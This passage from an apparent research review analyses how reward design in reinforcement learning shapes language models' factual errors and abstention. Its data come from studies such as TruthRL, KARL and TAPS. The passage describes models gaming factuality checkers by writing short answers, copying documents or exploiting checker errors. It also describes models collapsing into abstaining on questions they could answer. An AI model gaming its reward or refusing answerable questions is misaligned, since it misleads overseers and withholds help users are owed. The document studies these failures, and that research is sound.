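The comparison between VeriScore and the all-or-nothing reward is less even. The VeriScore run stopped after 1,000 steps instead of the usual 2,000 because the model was getting worse on the general tests. The description of this run also includes no relevance term, which Chen, Kulikov and colleagues had found necessary to keep answers helpful. The drop on AlpacaEval therefore mostly repeats their result for rewarding precision alone, and does not show that graded rewards always harm quality.

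Three other variants also lowered answer quality. One gave 1 if VeriScore was above one half and 0 otherwise, one scored the share of claims that no document contradicted, and one used the checker's rating from 0 to 10. The first is also a binary reward, so the advantage of the all-or-nothing reward seems to depend on checking the whole response for contradictions as well as on giving no partial credit.

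The model kept its general skills, including mathematics and programming, partly because Chen, Asai and colleagues stopped training if any general test score fell by more than 10%. Its biographies shrank from 30.0 claims to 13.6, but the number of true claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6. Removing about three quarters of the false claims while keeping almost all the true ones is strong evidence of self-knowledge. Unlike the main model of Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, this one did not recall more facts after training.

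### Why the model still answers

Under the all-or-nothing reward, abstaining always earns 1, while an answer with probability $p$ of being right earns about $p$ on average. Answering is therefore never better than abstaining, and the model could get full marks by abstaining on every question. This is the extreme case $t = 1$ of Kalai and colleagues' scheme, which gives $t$ points for an abstention.

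The KL penalty gives the model an incentive to answer. The optimal model under this penalty scales each response's original probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$. Right answers and abstentions both have $r = 1$, so their probabilities stay in the same ratio as before training, while wrong answers have almost no probability when $\beta$ is 0.001.

Suppose the original model answers a question correctly 20% of the time, wrongly 79% of the time, and abstains 1% of the time. The ideal model would answer it correctly 95% of the time and abstain 5% of the time. The ideal model would always abstain on a question that the original model never gets right. A real model has to do this on new questions without a checker, so the result depends on how well it can distinguish questions it sometimes gets right from questions it never does.

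In long answers, the same reward favours brevity. If each claim has a 10% chance of being false, a response with five claims is free of errors 59% of the time, and one with thirty claims only 4% of the time. Chen, Asai and colleagues found that a model trained with $\beta = 0.001$ wrote very short, uninformative answers, and that $\beta = 0.003$ prevented this. Their main runs used 0.003 for Qwen3-4B but 0.001 for Qwen3-8B, so the value of $\beta$ that works may depend on the model.

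### The forced-answer test

After this training, Qwen3-8B abstained on 55.2% of PopQA questions and 27.5% of GPQA questions. To check whether it abstained because it had lost knowledge, Chen, Asai and colleagues asked the same questions with a prompt that required a best guess. The table shows percentages of all questions. The shares of correct answers, and of abstentions before training, are calculated from the paper's error rates and accuracy on attempted questions.

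| | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Correct when forced to answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA, before training | 20.4 | 71.2 | 8.4 | 20.2 |
| PopQA, after training | 18.0 | 26.8 | 55.2 | 20.6 |
| GPQA, before training | 48.8 | 50.0 | 1.2 | 48.2 |
| GPQA, after training | 44.2 | 28.3 | 27.5 | 48.8 |

When forced to answer, the model did about as well as before. With Qwen3-4B, forced accuracy stayed at 16.4% on PopQA and fell from 44.2% to 42.6% on GPQA. The reward therefore seems to have changed which answers the model gave without changing its knowledge. Without this test, the slight drop in correct answers when it was not forced to answer could have looked like forgetting.

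The forced answers also show how well the model chose when to abstain. On PopQA it got 20.6% right when forced to answer and 18.0% when it could abstain. If the option to abstain didn't change its answers to the questions it attempted, then its forced answers to the questions it declined were right only about 5% of the time. Abstaining at random at the same rate would have left it with about 10% correct instead of 18%. On GPQA the same calculation gives about 17% for the declined questions, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so the change of prompt probably also altered some answers to the questions it attempted.

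These results count against the version of the capacity explanation in which a model cannot tell what it does not know. Before training, Qwen3-8B answered 71% of PopQA questions wrongly, even though the prompt told it to reply "I don't know" when uncertain. After training, it answered 27% wrongly with much the same knowledge. Training could not have taught it to withhold mainly wrong answers unless something in the model distinguished many of them from right ones.

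However, the test does not show that an earlier reward had taught the model to guess, since a new reward can suppress errors whatever their cause. It also provides little evidence about facts that the model has stored but cannot recall, because forcing an answer does not make them easier to retrieve. Equal totals can result from gains on some questions and losses on others. Chen, Asai and colleagues also did not compare the trained model with the original at matched coverage, so training may have added little to the distinguishing ability the model already had.

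The test also helps answer the objection that the retrieved documents might have taught the model new facts. The model never sees these documents, but the scores carry some information about them. Each score carries at most one bit, and 2,000 steps with 16 prompts per step and 8 responses per prompt produce 256,000 scores, enough in principle to convey about 30,000 birthdays. But any facts learned this way would mainly concern the training questions, and forced accuracy on PopQA and GPQA barely changed, which suggests that the model did not reduce its errors there by learning the answers.

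### Errors in the checker

The model learns to make claims that the checker accepts, even where the checker is wrong. Amatya and colleagues had two people label 300 claims that VeriScore had judged. Where the two agreed, VeriScore was correct on 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. Training on its scores therefore discourages true claims that a web search does not confirm, and these are likely to be about obscure subjects.

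The all-or-nothing reward has the opposite weakness. It passes invented details about little-known people, because documents are unlikely to contradict them. Chen, Asai and colleagues partly guard against this in their tests, which count a claim about a person as false unless retrieved text supports it and check PopQA answers against an answer key. The gains on these tests suggest that the model did not mainly learn to invent details that nobody could check.

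Neither checker tests whether a true claim is relevant to the answer. In Amatya and colleagues' own run of the graded reward, 36% of the biographies contained true but irrelevant claims. Other models that wrote at length included such claims about as often, so the reward may not have caused them. However, it did give higher scores to biographies that contained more of them.

When a model answers from documents in its prompt, it can also game the reward by copying them. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) found that common defences against copying only move the problem elsewhere. It also cites a result that a KL penalty does not prevent gaming if the reward is occasionally wrong by an enormous amount. A reward of 0 or 1 cannot be wrong by that much, but the very short answers at $\beta = 0.001$ show that a model can game it too.

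### Replications and larger models

Attempts to repeat these results in 2026 only partly succeeded. Amatya and colleagues retrained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with the graded reward and raised precision by 1.1 points on biographies and 2.8 points on general factual questions, compared with 21.2 and 19.5 points in the original study. The number of true claims fell slightly. But they ran only 400 steps, about a tenth of the original training, and trained a small LoRA adapter instead of the whole model. They say the result shows the limit of what a tenth of the training can achieve and does not refute the method.

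Their results on short questions are more worrying. Before training, the model abstained on 81% of SimpleQA questions and answered 15% wrongly. After training, it abstained on 41% and answered 53% wrongly. Nearly all of this change came from the fine-tuning on long answers before GRPO. The short GRPO run did not reverse it, which is what one would expect when the reward gives almost nothing for abstaining.

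Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Only Say What You Know*, tried both rewards on four models, including Qwen3-14B, which is larger than any model trained in the two original studies. Their score combines precision with the number of true claims, up to a target number for each test set, so a model cannot do well merely by writing less. The table shows averages over five test sets.

| Model | Before GRPO | VeriScore reward | All-or-nothing reward |
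|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 60.6 | 59.9 | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.6 | 65.2 | 65.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.5 | 69.2 | 68.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.5 | 68.0 | 68.1 |

The two rewards did about equally well on every model, and neither clearly helped the two smaller Qwen models. This is hard to reconcile with Chen, Asai and colleagues' finding that Qwen3-8B kept nearly all its true claims in biographies and dropped most of the false ones, which should raise the combined score. In Luo and colleagues' runs, the Qwen models probably lost true claims along with false ones. The gains on Qwen3-14B are encouraging but small, and leading commercial systems are far larger than 14 billion parameters.

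*From Refuse to Richness* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also found that an all-or-nothing reward can make answers less complete. Its version is stricter, because one unsupported sentence reduces the reward to 0 even if nothing contradicts that sentence. Completeness was measured with a *rubric*, a checklist of points that a good answer to each question should cover. Many of the tests supply a document, so the results are only partly about facts that a model recalls from its weights.

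| Model and reward | Responses without unsupported sentences | Rubric coverage | Claims per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, no training | 21% | 46% | 16.0 |
| with the all-or-nothing reward | 41% | 33% | 11.7 |
| with support, rubric and relevance | 27% | 50% | 24.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, no training | 21% | 36% | 19.4 |
| with the all-or-nothing reward | 51% | 16% | 8.6 |
| with support, rubric and relevance | 38% | 46% | 17.8 |

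In early runs, the Llama model's responses shrank so quickly that Wang, Yang and colleagues added a penalty for answers that were too short. The mixed reward gives half its weight to full support and most of the rest to the rubric. It made both models' answers more complete than before, but with much smaller gains in support.

Writing biographies without a document was the hardest test. About 10% of Qwen3-4B's biographies had no unsupported sentence before training, and fewer than 1% did after training with any of the rewards. Wang, Yang and colleagues attribute the low scores to missing knowledge about the people described. That may explain why the claims were false, but it doesn't explain why Qwen3-4B kept making them, since a model that lacks the facts could still pass by writing less. The Llama model did so under a reward that added small bonuses for detail and relevance to the all-or-nothing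 score. It cut its biographies from about 13 claims to between 3 and 5, and 16% or 41% of them then passed, depending on which language model judged them.

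## Training models to abstain

A factuality reward mostly affects which claims a model includes in a long answer. When asked a short question, such as one about a birthday, the model either gives a date or says "I don't know". Researchers have taught models when to abstain by including "I don't know" responses in the training text and, more recently, by giving abstention its own reward.

### Labels that record what a model knew

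The early methods used supervised fine-tuning. In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) argued that ordinary fine-tuning teaches a model to guess, because every training question comes with a full answer whether or not the model knows it. They asked the model each training question once and compared its answer with the key. They then trained the model on the key's answer to every question, followed by "I am sure" if the model had been right and "I am unsure" if it had been wrong. Some later papers use the name R-Tuning for a simpler version that replaces the answer with "I don't know".

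One variant of R-Tuning sorted the questions without an answer key. It had the model answer each question ten times and labeled the half with the most varied answers "unsure". In eight of twelve comparisons, this variant was better than the original method at ranking right answers above wrong ones. The consistency of a model's answers therefore gave much the same information as the answer key.

Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?*, collected ten answers from Llama-2-7B-chat to each question in TriviaQA. They counted a question as known only if all ten answers were right, and trained the model to reply to every other question with a fixed sentence admitting ignorance. On up to 78.96% of test questions, the trained model either answered correctly or abstained when the question counted as unknown. Under this strict standard, a question that the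 model gets right nine times out of ten counts as unknown, so abstaining on it counts as a success.

Fine-tuning on these labels also made the model decline questions it could answer. DPO reduced this problem, using preference pairs that ranked a correct answer above "I don't know" for known questions and "I don't know" above a wrong answer for unknown ones. Cheng and colleagues also found that the model abstains more when a stricter standard for counting a question as known puts "I don't know" on more training questions.

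Labels that mark which questions a model should answer with "I don't know" go out of date as the model changes. Suppose a model gets a question right in one attempt out of ten, so researchers label that question "I don't know". If training then improves the model's recall to six attempts out of ten, the label still trains it to abstain. Fine-tuning can also make a model forget facts, as Gekhman and colleagues showed, and the label then trains it to answer a question it can no longer get right. The labels also fit only the model whose answers they were based on, so a larger or newer model needs its own set.

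### A reward between right and wrong

Reinforcement learning doesn't need these labels, because it scores the answers that the model is giving now. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, trained models using GRPO with a *ternary reward*:

$$r = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if the answer is correct} \\ \;\;\,0 & \text{if the model abstains} \\ -1 & \text{if the answer is wrong} \end{cases}$$

With a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, the threshold for answering is a 50% chance of being right. Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *TIAR* that this threshold is the same for every question, however hard it is.

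GRPO compares each reply with the average reward of its group. If a group of $G$ replies contains $n_c$ correct and $n_w$ wrong ones, that average is $(n_c - n_w)/G$. An abstention earns 0, so training makes abstaining more probable when wrong replies outnumber correct ones, and less probable in the reverse case. With five correct replies, one wrong reply and two abstentions, the average is 0.5, so abstaining becomes less probable. With one correct reply, five wrong ones and two abstentions, it is −0.5, so abstaining becomes more probable. By Wei and colleagues' own formula, a group discourages abstention only if correct replies outnumber wrong ones, although they describe any group with a correct reply as doing so. Unlike a fixed label, this reward encourages or discourages abstaining according to the model's current success rate on each question.

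For comparison, they trained copies with a binary reward of +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else. Because GRPO standardises the rewards, this has the same effect as using 1 and 0.

### Binary and ternary rewards compared

Wei and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on questions from CRAG, a benchmark for factual question answering. They tested both models on other CRAG questions and on Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MuSiQue, which were not used in training. HotpotQA and MuSiQue require the model to combine several facts. Every prompt included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if uncertain. A larger Llama model compared the answers with the answer key.

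The drop in wrong answers from 43.5% to 19.4% in the paper's abstract is for Llama answering CRAG questions with retrieved web pages in its prompt. The table shows the results without retrieval, averaged over the four test sets. The first two columns of figures come from the paper, and the last two are calculated from them.

| Model and training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
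| Qwen2.5-7B, no further training | 22.7% | 61.4% | 15.9% | 73% |
| fine-tuned on right answers | 21.3% | 78.7% | 0% | 79% |
| fine-tuned with "I don't know" labels | 9.8% | 11.3% | 78.9% | 54% |
| binary reward | 28.6% | 70.6% | 0.8% | 71% |
| ternary reward | 18.6% | 12.9% | 68.5% | 41% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, no further training | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% | 62% |
| fine-tuned on right answers | 24.8% | 75.2% | 0% | 75% |
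| fine-tuned with "I don't know" labels | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% | 63% |
| binary reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% | 63% |
| ternary reward | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% | 40% |

The ternary reward removed more than half of Llama's wrong answers, but Llama also lost about one correct answer per hundred questions. Qwen lost about four. The labels did much worse, making Llama abstain almost as often as the ternary reward did without changing its risk from before training. Random abstention would have had the same effect on risk.

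Comparing the binary and ternary copies comes closest to the experiment that an earlier section called for, in which only the reward differs. Before training, Llama abstained on about 15% of questions. Training with the binary reward reduced this to zero, raising the share of wrong answers by 10 points and correct answers by 5. The ternary copy trained on the same questions and abstained more than before, so the questions cannot explain why the binary copy stopped abstaining. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Song, Shi and Zhao saw a similar loss of abstention after training on mathematics, but they did not train a ternary copy for comparison. Binary grading therefore caused some of Llama's hallucinations, though most of the wrong answers predated this training.

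However, fine-tuning on correct answers eliminated abstention just as completely without any grading of the model's guesses, so a reward was not necessary for this effect. It also lowered the share of correct answers, which is consistent with the harm caused by fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts.

The comparison also shows how well the ternary copy of Llama chose when to abstain. If it would have given the same answers as the binary copy when made to answer everything, its 48.5 abstentions per hundred questions withheld only 5.7 correct answers. About 12% of the withheld answers would therefore have been right, compared with 37% if it had abstained at random.

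Wei and colleagues' main score is the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones. Without retrieval, the ternary reward raised this score from −38.7 to 5.7 for Qwen and from −20.9 to 10.5 for Llama. These gains are large, but both models started below 0, the score of a model that never answers. On MuSiQue, both trained models still scored below 0.

### Fixed labels against fresh scores

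Wei and colleagues also tested whether labeling unknown questions improves results with the ternary reward. They sampled 256 answers to each training question, labeled the question unknown if none was right, and gave +1 instead of 0 for abstaining on it. With retrieval, this lowered Llama's average score over the four test sets from 25.6 to 23.2. They attribute the drop to the labels staying fixed while the model's knowledge changed. The same labels raised the score from 4.5 to 11.7 when added to the binary reward, which otherwise gives no credit for abstaining.

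Relabelling during training helps up to a point. DPO on a fixed set of pairs scored −10.1. When Wei and colleagues rebuilt the pairs after each round, the score rose to 12.6 by the third round, then fell to −2.0 in the fourth. Losing most of the gain despite fresh labels suggests that outdated labels were not the only problem.

Training on "I don't know" labels can also make a model abstain on problems in other subjects that it could already solve. Before training, Llama solved 83.0% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K. After fine-tuning on CRAG questions with these labels, it abstained on 91.3% of the GSM8K problems and solved 2.4%. The copy trained with the ternary reward abstained on 2.7% and solved 84.6%.

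Pan and colleagues tried to make the reward follow the model's ability more closely. Their method, TIAR, adds $1 - 2\hat{p}$ to the GRPO value of each abstention, where $\hat{p}$ is the share of correct answers among the attempts in the group. This raises the value of abstaining on hard questions and lowers it on easy ones. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, TIAR beat the ternary reward on only 17 of the 31 datasets in AbstentionBench, measured by a score that penalises both missed and needless abstentions. Each method had only one training run of 20 steps. One might expect a small gain, since the added term always pushes in the same direction as the ternary reward.

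### Raising the reward step by step

If rewards control guessing, a higher reward for abstaining should produce more abstention. Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* using MedMCQA, a set of four-option questions from medical entrance exams, with "I Don't Know" added as a fifth option. They used GRPO to train separate copies of Granite-3.3-2B and Qwen-3-4B. The reward was always +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, while the reward for abstaining ranged from −0.5 to 0.3.

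An answer with probability $p$ of being right has an average reward of $2p - 1$. If the reward for abstaining is $a$, answering is better than abstaining when $p$ is above $(1+a)/2$. The second column gives this threshold. The other figures are percentages of all questions.

| Reward for abstaining | Answering pays above | Granite: correct | Granite: wrong | Granite: abstained | Qwen: correct | Qwen: wrong | Qwen: abstained |
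|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training, no fifth option | | 46.8 | 53.2 | | 67.5 | 32.5 | |
| No training | | 44.8 | 48.6 | 6.6 | 65.4 | 27.3 | 7.3 |
| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1 | 50.8 | 0 | 60.6 | 39.3 | 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4 | 46.4 | 7 | 60.0 | 33.3 | 6.5 |
| 0 | 50% | 15 | 6 | 78 | 55.7 | 27.0 | 16 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0 | 0 | 100 | 48.0 | 10.3 | 41 |

Both models abstain more often as the reward for abstaining rises. At a reward of −0.5, neither model abstains, which is the best policy on four-option questions because even a random guess is right 25% of the time.

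Granite went from almost no abstention to total abstention over a narrow range of rewards. It had some self-knowledge, because at a reward of 0 it still answered about a fifth of the questions and got roughly 70% of those right. But a model with no self-knowledge would behave similarly. If Granite estimated the same 47% or so chance of being right for every answer, it should answer everything when the threshold is 37.5% and nothing when it is 50%. The total abstention at a reward of 0.3 could also be an *abstention collapse*, a training failure that the next section covers.

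Qwen changes more gradually, as expected if a model's confidence varies from one question to the next. At the highest reward, its wrong answers fell to 10.3%, from 32.5% for the original model without the fifth option. Adding that option had already reduced the figure to 27.3% before any training. The share of correct answers also fell, from 67.5% to 48.0%.

Abstention probably does not explain all of that loss, because the copy with a reward of −0.5 never abstained and still answered only 60.6% of questions correctly. Per hundred questions, the copy with a reward of 0.3 gave 29 fewer wrong answers and 12.6 fewer correct ones than this copy. By that measure, about 31% of the answers it withheld would have been right, compared with about 61% if it had withheld answers at random. Jha and colleagues used only about 100 test questions, so a figure near 50% has a margin of error of about 10 points.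 The large shifts are convincing, but the differences between neighbouring rewards are often too small to interpret.

Wei and colleagues found a similar pattern in a shorter sweep, using Llama on CRAG with retrieval. As they raised the reward for abstaining from −0.5 to 0 and then to 0.5, abstention rose from 15% to 24% and then to 34%. Per hundred questions, the first step removed 7.5 wrong answers and 1.1 correct ones, while the second removed 3.6 wrong answers and 6.1 correct ones. A model that withholds its least reliable answers first would show this pattern, because the answers it withholds later are more often right.

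Abstention does not always change so predictably with the reward. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* trained models with abstention rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5 in its main experiments. Coverage differed by less than five percentage points between the three rewards in eight of the nine combinations of model and test set. The sweep by Jha and colleagues also failed on open-ended mathematics, for reasons the next section explains. A reward can therefore make a model start or stop abstaining, but it does not reliably control how much the model abstains.

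### The original model at matched coverage

A trained model that abstains well may have learned to recognise its errors, or it may have begun to use information it already had. To find out which, *Strong yet Controllable* (October 2026) compared models trained by TruthRL's method with the same models before that training, at matched coverage. It trained three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct) separately on each of three question sets (Natural Questions, PopQA and TriviaQA), all without retrieval.

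To decide which of the original model's answers to withhold, the paper tried three measures of confidence:

- The average log-probability of the words in the answer.
- The probability that the model gives to "True" when a second prompt shows it the question with its own answer and asks whether the answer is true.
- Semantic entropy, calculated from ten extra answers to the same question.

The table gives distinguishing ability, the share of abstentions where the original model was wrong, averaged over the nine combinations. The figure for random abstention is calculated from the paper's error rates.

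| How the answers were withheld | Distinguishing ability |
|---|---|
| At random | about 55% |
| Original model, log-probability | 59.47% |
| Original model, "True" or "False" | 74.84% |
| Original model, semantic entropy | 84.64% |
| Model trained with the ternary reward | 84.29% |

The apparent benefit of abstention training depends heavily on which measure of uncertainty the experimenter chooses. With semantic entropy, the original model withheld its errors as well as the trained one did, and slightly better in six of the nine combinations. With log-probability alone, the original model would have appeared to contain almost no information about its own errors, and training would have appeared to add a great deal.

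The trained models still had a lower risk, averaging 26.9% compared with 31.3% for the original models with semantic entropy. In the earlier decomposition of risk, the difference comes from answering ability, which was positive in all nine combinations and averaged 5.07%. The trained models gave better answers but were no better at choosing which ones to withhold. The ternary reward gives a point for each correct answer, as binary grading does, so this improvement may have nothing to do with how the reward treats abstention.

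Semantic entropy is computed outside the model, but only from the model's own answers, without an answer key. It requires ten extra answers per question, while a trained model answers or abstains in a single reply, so training reduced the computation needed to use the information. The equal averages don't prove that the trained model relies on the same information, because the two methods could abstain on different questions and still get the same score.

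### Training for accuracy and withholding afterwards

If the advantage of abstention training comes from better answers, training for accuracy alone should give the same advantage. *Strong yet Controllable* calls this alternative *Train for Accuracy, then Post-hoc Select*, or TAPS. In the first stage, GRPO trains the model with a reward of +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, and the prompt does not mention "I don't know". In the second, a confidence measure outside the model filters out every answer that scores below a threshold.

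For the second stage, the paper tested semantic entropy and a probe of the model's activations. It compared the results with R-Tuning, TruthRL's ternary reward, and UCPO, a variant of the ternary method that adjusts the value of abstaining during training. The table gives the average risk over the nine combinations, at the coverage of each abstention-trained model.

| | R-Tuning | Ternary reward | UCPO |
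|---|---|---|---|
| Average coverage | 43% | 56% | 41% |
| Risk of the abstention-trained model | 29.0% | 26.9% | 32.0% |
| Original model with semantic entropy | 23.6% | 31.3% | 24.6% |
| Original model with a probe | 24.8% | 31.5% | 26.1% |
| TAPS with semantic entropy | 22.8% | 27.4% | 25.5% |
| TAPS with a probe | 20.9% | 26.0% | 22.6% |

Models trained with R-Tuning or UCPO did worse than the models they started from, once those starting models had a good way of withholding answers. This contradicts the original R-Tuning paper's claim that learning uncertainty during training works better than filtering answers by uncertainty afterwards. But that paper used older models and a weaker filter, which only counted how many of ten answers agreed.

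TAPS with a probe had the lowest average risk in every column, but its advantage over the ternary reward is less certain than its advantage over the other methods. Across three versions of that reward, TAPS did better in 17 of 27 comparisons, with an average advantage of 1.5 points. All of this advantage came from Qwen3-8B, where it averaged about 5 points, and TAPS did slightly worse on the other two models. The results therefore suggest that training for accuracy can match abstention training, but not that it is generally better.

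TAPS has a clearer advantage in control, because moving its threshold changes its coverage without new training. A hospital and a quiz app could therefore use the same model with different tolerances for error. A probe can also filter the answers of a model that has learned to abstain, but it can only reduce coverage further, because the model has not answered the questions it declined. However, fitting the probe requires answers already marked right or wrong.

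Accuracy training raised the share of correct answers in all nine combinations, by 2.4 to 5.9 points. But on all three measures that rely on the model's outputs, it often made Llama's confidence a worse guide to which answers were right, especially on Natural Questions and TriviaQA. The probe stayed comparatively accurate after refitting. In this model, binary grading seems to have made errors harder to detect from the outputs, while much of the information about them remained in the activations.

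### Self-knowledge before the reward

These experiments strongly support one part of the reward explanation, that the reward affects how often a model guesses. TruthRL compared two copies of Llama trained on the same questions with different rewards. One abstained on nearly half of the test questions, and the other never abstained. The sweep on MedMCQA also supports this. Neither result would make sense if models guessed only because they were unable to abstain.

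These results also count against the strongest claim about poor self-knowledge, that models cannot tell their likely errors from their correct answers. The original models' answers already varied more when they were wrong, and withholding the answers that varied most worked as well as abstention training. Wei and colleagues saw another sign of this ability in Llama before they trained it. When they took the most common of several replies, using more samples led to fewer wrong answers, more correct ones and more abstentions. Fine-tuning on answers and training with the binary reward both largely removed this benefit of extra samples.

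These results don't explain why the models lacked the right answers. Without retrieval, even the copy of Llama trained only for accuracy got 37% of Wei and colleagues' questions right. When a model switches from giving a wrong birthday to saying "I don't know", the change doesn't show whether the correct date was missing from its weights or merely hard to recall.

It is also unclear why the original models guessed. Their developers had already post-trained them, and these experiments did not vary that training. Binary grading eliminated the remaining abstention, but the guessing before that could be due to earlier rewards, fine-tuning on full answers, or pretraining.

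Finally, even after training with the ternary reward, Llama was wrong 40% of the time when it answered without retrieval rather than abstaining. Some of these errors are expected, because answering earns a higher average reward than abstaining whenever the answer is more likely right than wrong. Others may be confident errors of the kind that Simhi and colleagues found, which a model repeats consistently and which semantic entropy would therefore not detect. A larger penalty for wrong answers could remove the first kind of error, but it would remove the second only if the model had some other sign that those answers were wrong.

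## Why abstention training fails

Rewarding a model for abstaining doesn't always teach it to abstain well. Some trained models never abstain, some abstain on nearly every question, and others don't adjust to the stakes stated in the prompt. The models may be unable to distinguish questions they can answer correctly from those they can't, which is the capacity explanation. But training may also have failed to produce a behaviour the models were capable of. If a different training method or a filter on the answers produced better decisions from the same model, that would be evidence for this second explanation.

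### Abstentions that the model never samples

Jha and colleagues saw no abstention when they trained Granite-3.3-2B on open-ended mathematics problems. Before training, the model abstained on only 0.03% of the problems, although the prompt told it to answer only if it was certain. These problems test reasoning rather than recall, but the same failure could occur with factual questions. The table shows percentages of all problems, with the reward for abstaining in brackets.

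| Training of Granite-3.3-2B | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.0 | 54.0 | 0.03 |
| GRPO (−0.25) | 66.0 | 34.0 | 0 |
| Random "I don't know" labels, then GRPO (−0.5) | 35.0 | 26.0 | 39.0 |
| "I don't know" labels where the model was wrong, then GRPO (−0.5) | 21.3 | 33.7 | 44.4 |

With a reward of −0.25 for abstaining, the model does better to abstain than to answer when its chance of being right is below 37.5%. Its chance was probably below that on many of the problems it got wrong. But GRPO can only reinforce replies that the model produces, and the model abstained in only 0.03% of replies. GRPO samples a group of eight replies for each problem, so about one group in 400 contains an abstention, or about 20 groups in a pass through the 8,000 training problems.

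Jha and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on data with "I don't know" in place of some answers, so that it would sample abstentions. In the version that used "I don't know" for questions the model had got wrong, raising the reward for abstaining from −0.95 to −0.25 then raised abstention from 5% to 81%. The share of its answers that were right rose from 27% to 46%, so the model was withholding wrong answers more often than right ones.

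However, the fine-tuning removed many correct answers. Jha and colleagues point out that, measured as shares of all problems, random labels halved the original model's wrong answers and removed only about a tenth of its correct ones. But compared with GRPO alone, the same model gave 31 fewer correct answers per hundred problems and only 8 fewer wrong ones.

### Abstention collapse

The opposite failure is abstention collapse, in which the model learns to decline nearly every question. *KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on Natural Questions with the ternary reward. Early in training, abstention rose rapidly and correct answers became rarer. It reports that models trained this way often end up abstaining on every question. Every reply in a group then earns the same reward, so GRPO stops updating the model, which cannot recover.

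Gao and colleagues blame groups that contain only wrong answers and abstentions, which were the most common mixed groups that included an abstention. If six of eight replies are wrong and two are abstentions, GRPO gives each abstention an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong answer −0.58. Because GRPO standardises the rewards, these advantages are the same whether abstaining earns 0 or −0.9, provided a wrong answer earns −1. This may be why the models in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* abstained far more when the reward for abstaining rose from −1 to −0.9, but their abstention rate changed little as it rose further.

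Abstaining is the right lesson for a question the model cannot answer. The damage comes when the model applies it to questions it can answer, before training has strengthened its correct answers. KARL tries to prevent this with a reward that depends on the group:

- If at least one reply is correct, correct replies earn +1, and wrong answers and abstentions both earn −1.
- If no reply is correct, abstentions earn +1 and wrong answers earn −1.

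Training has two stages. The first stage uses binary grading for some questions, under which a group containing only wrong answers and abstentions produces no update. The new reward, used for the other questions, keeps the model from losing the ability to abstain. The second stage uses the new reward for all questions. The table gives percentages for Llama on Natural Questions and BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions not in the training data.

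| Training | Natural Questions: correct | Wrong | Abstained | BioASQ: correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7 | 55.3 | 6.0 | 55.8 | 43.9 | 0.3 |
| Binary reward | 56.3 | 43.7 | 0 | 66.0 | 34.0 | 0 |
| Ternary reward | 34.9 | 11.5 | 53.6 | 39.0 | 4.0 | 57.0 |
| KARL | 42.7 | 16.7 | 40.6 | 57.7 | 9.5 | 32.8 |

The copy trained on the ternary reward in this comparison had not collapsed, but it was too cautious even by the standard of that reward. Scored with the ternary reward, it averages 0.35 points per question on BioASQ, while KARL averages 0.48. KARL also scores higher on Natural Questions and the two other factual test sets. The model was therefore capable of a policy that earned more, but training on the ternary reward did not find it.

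Part of KARL's higher coverage comes from a more lenient reward. When the other seven replies in a group of eight all attempt an answer, abstaining has a higher average reward than answering only if the chance of being right is below about 20%, compared with 50% under the ternary reward. This helps explain why KARL gives more wrong answers as well as more correct ones.

### Why the KL penalty may not prevent collapse

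Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, prove that the KL penalty can fail to stop a model that used to answer most questions from declining them all.

They model the decision to answer as a gate. For each question, the model computes a number $v$ and answers with probability $p = \sigma(v)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. As in the earlier threshold rule, a wrong answer costs $L$ points, so an answer with probability $q$ of being right earns $m = q - L(1-q)$ on average. The training signal on $v$ is then

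$$p(1-p)\,\big[\,m - \beta\,(v - v_0)\,\big]$$

where $v_0$ is the value of $v$ before training. The term $m$ is the push from the reward, and $\beta(v - v_0)$ is the pull of the KL penalty back towards the original model. The factor $p(1-p)$ multiplies both. It is close to 0 when the model almost always or almost never answers, and the gate is then *saturated*.

The pull of the KL penalty weakens as the model moves towards declining everything. Suppose a model originally answers 88% of the time. When its answer rate drops from 1% to 0.01%, the factor $p(1-p)$ falls from about 0.01 to about 0.0001, while the distance $v - v_0$ grows only from 6.6 to 11.2. The pull therefore becomes nearly 60 times weaker.

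If every question had its own gate, the shared factor would slow training but not change its final result. With a small $\beta$, the model would learn to answer when $m$ is positive and abstain when it is negative. Collapse can occur only if questions share part of their gate, so that training the model to decline one question also lowers its answer rate on another.

For example, suppose a model is right 90% of the time on half of the questions and 20% of the time on the rest. With a penalty of 4.5 for a wrong answer, it should answer only when its chance of being right is above 82%, which means only the easy half. Answering an easy question earns 0.45 on average, and answering a hard one loses 3.4. The average across both is a loss of about 1.5, so training pushes the shared gate down for all questions. The model could later learn to separate the easy questions from the hard ones, but the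 training signal for that is also multiplied by $p(1-p)$ and is nearly zero by then. With a penalty of 1, the average is a gain of 0.1, and the collapse does not occur.

The proof has three conditions, and without any one of them the models it covers do not collapse:

- Answering every question loses points on average.
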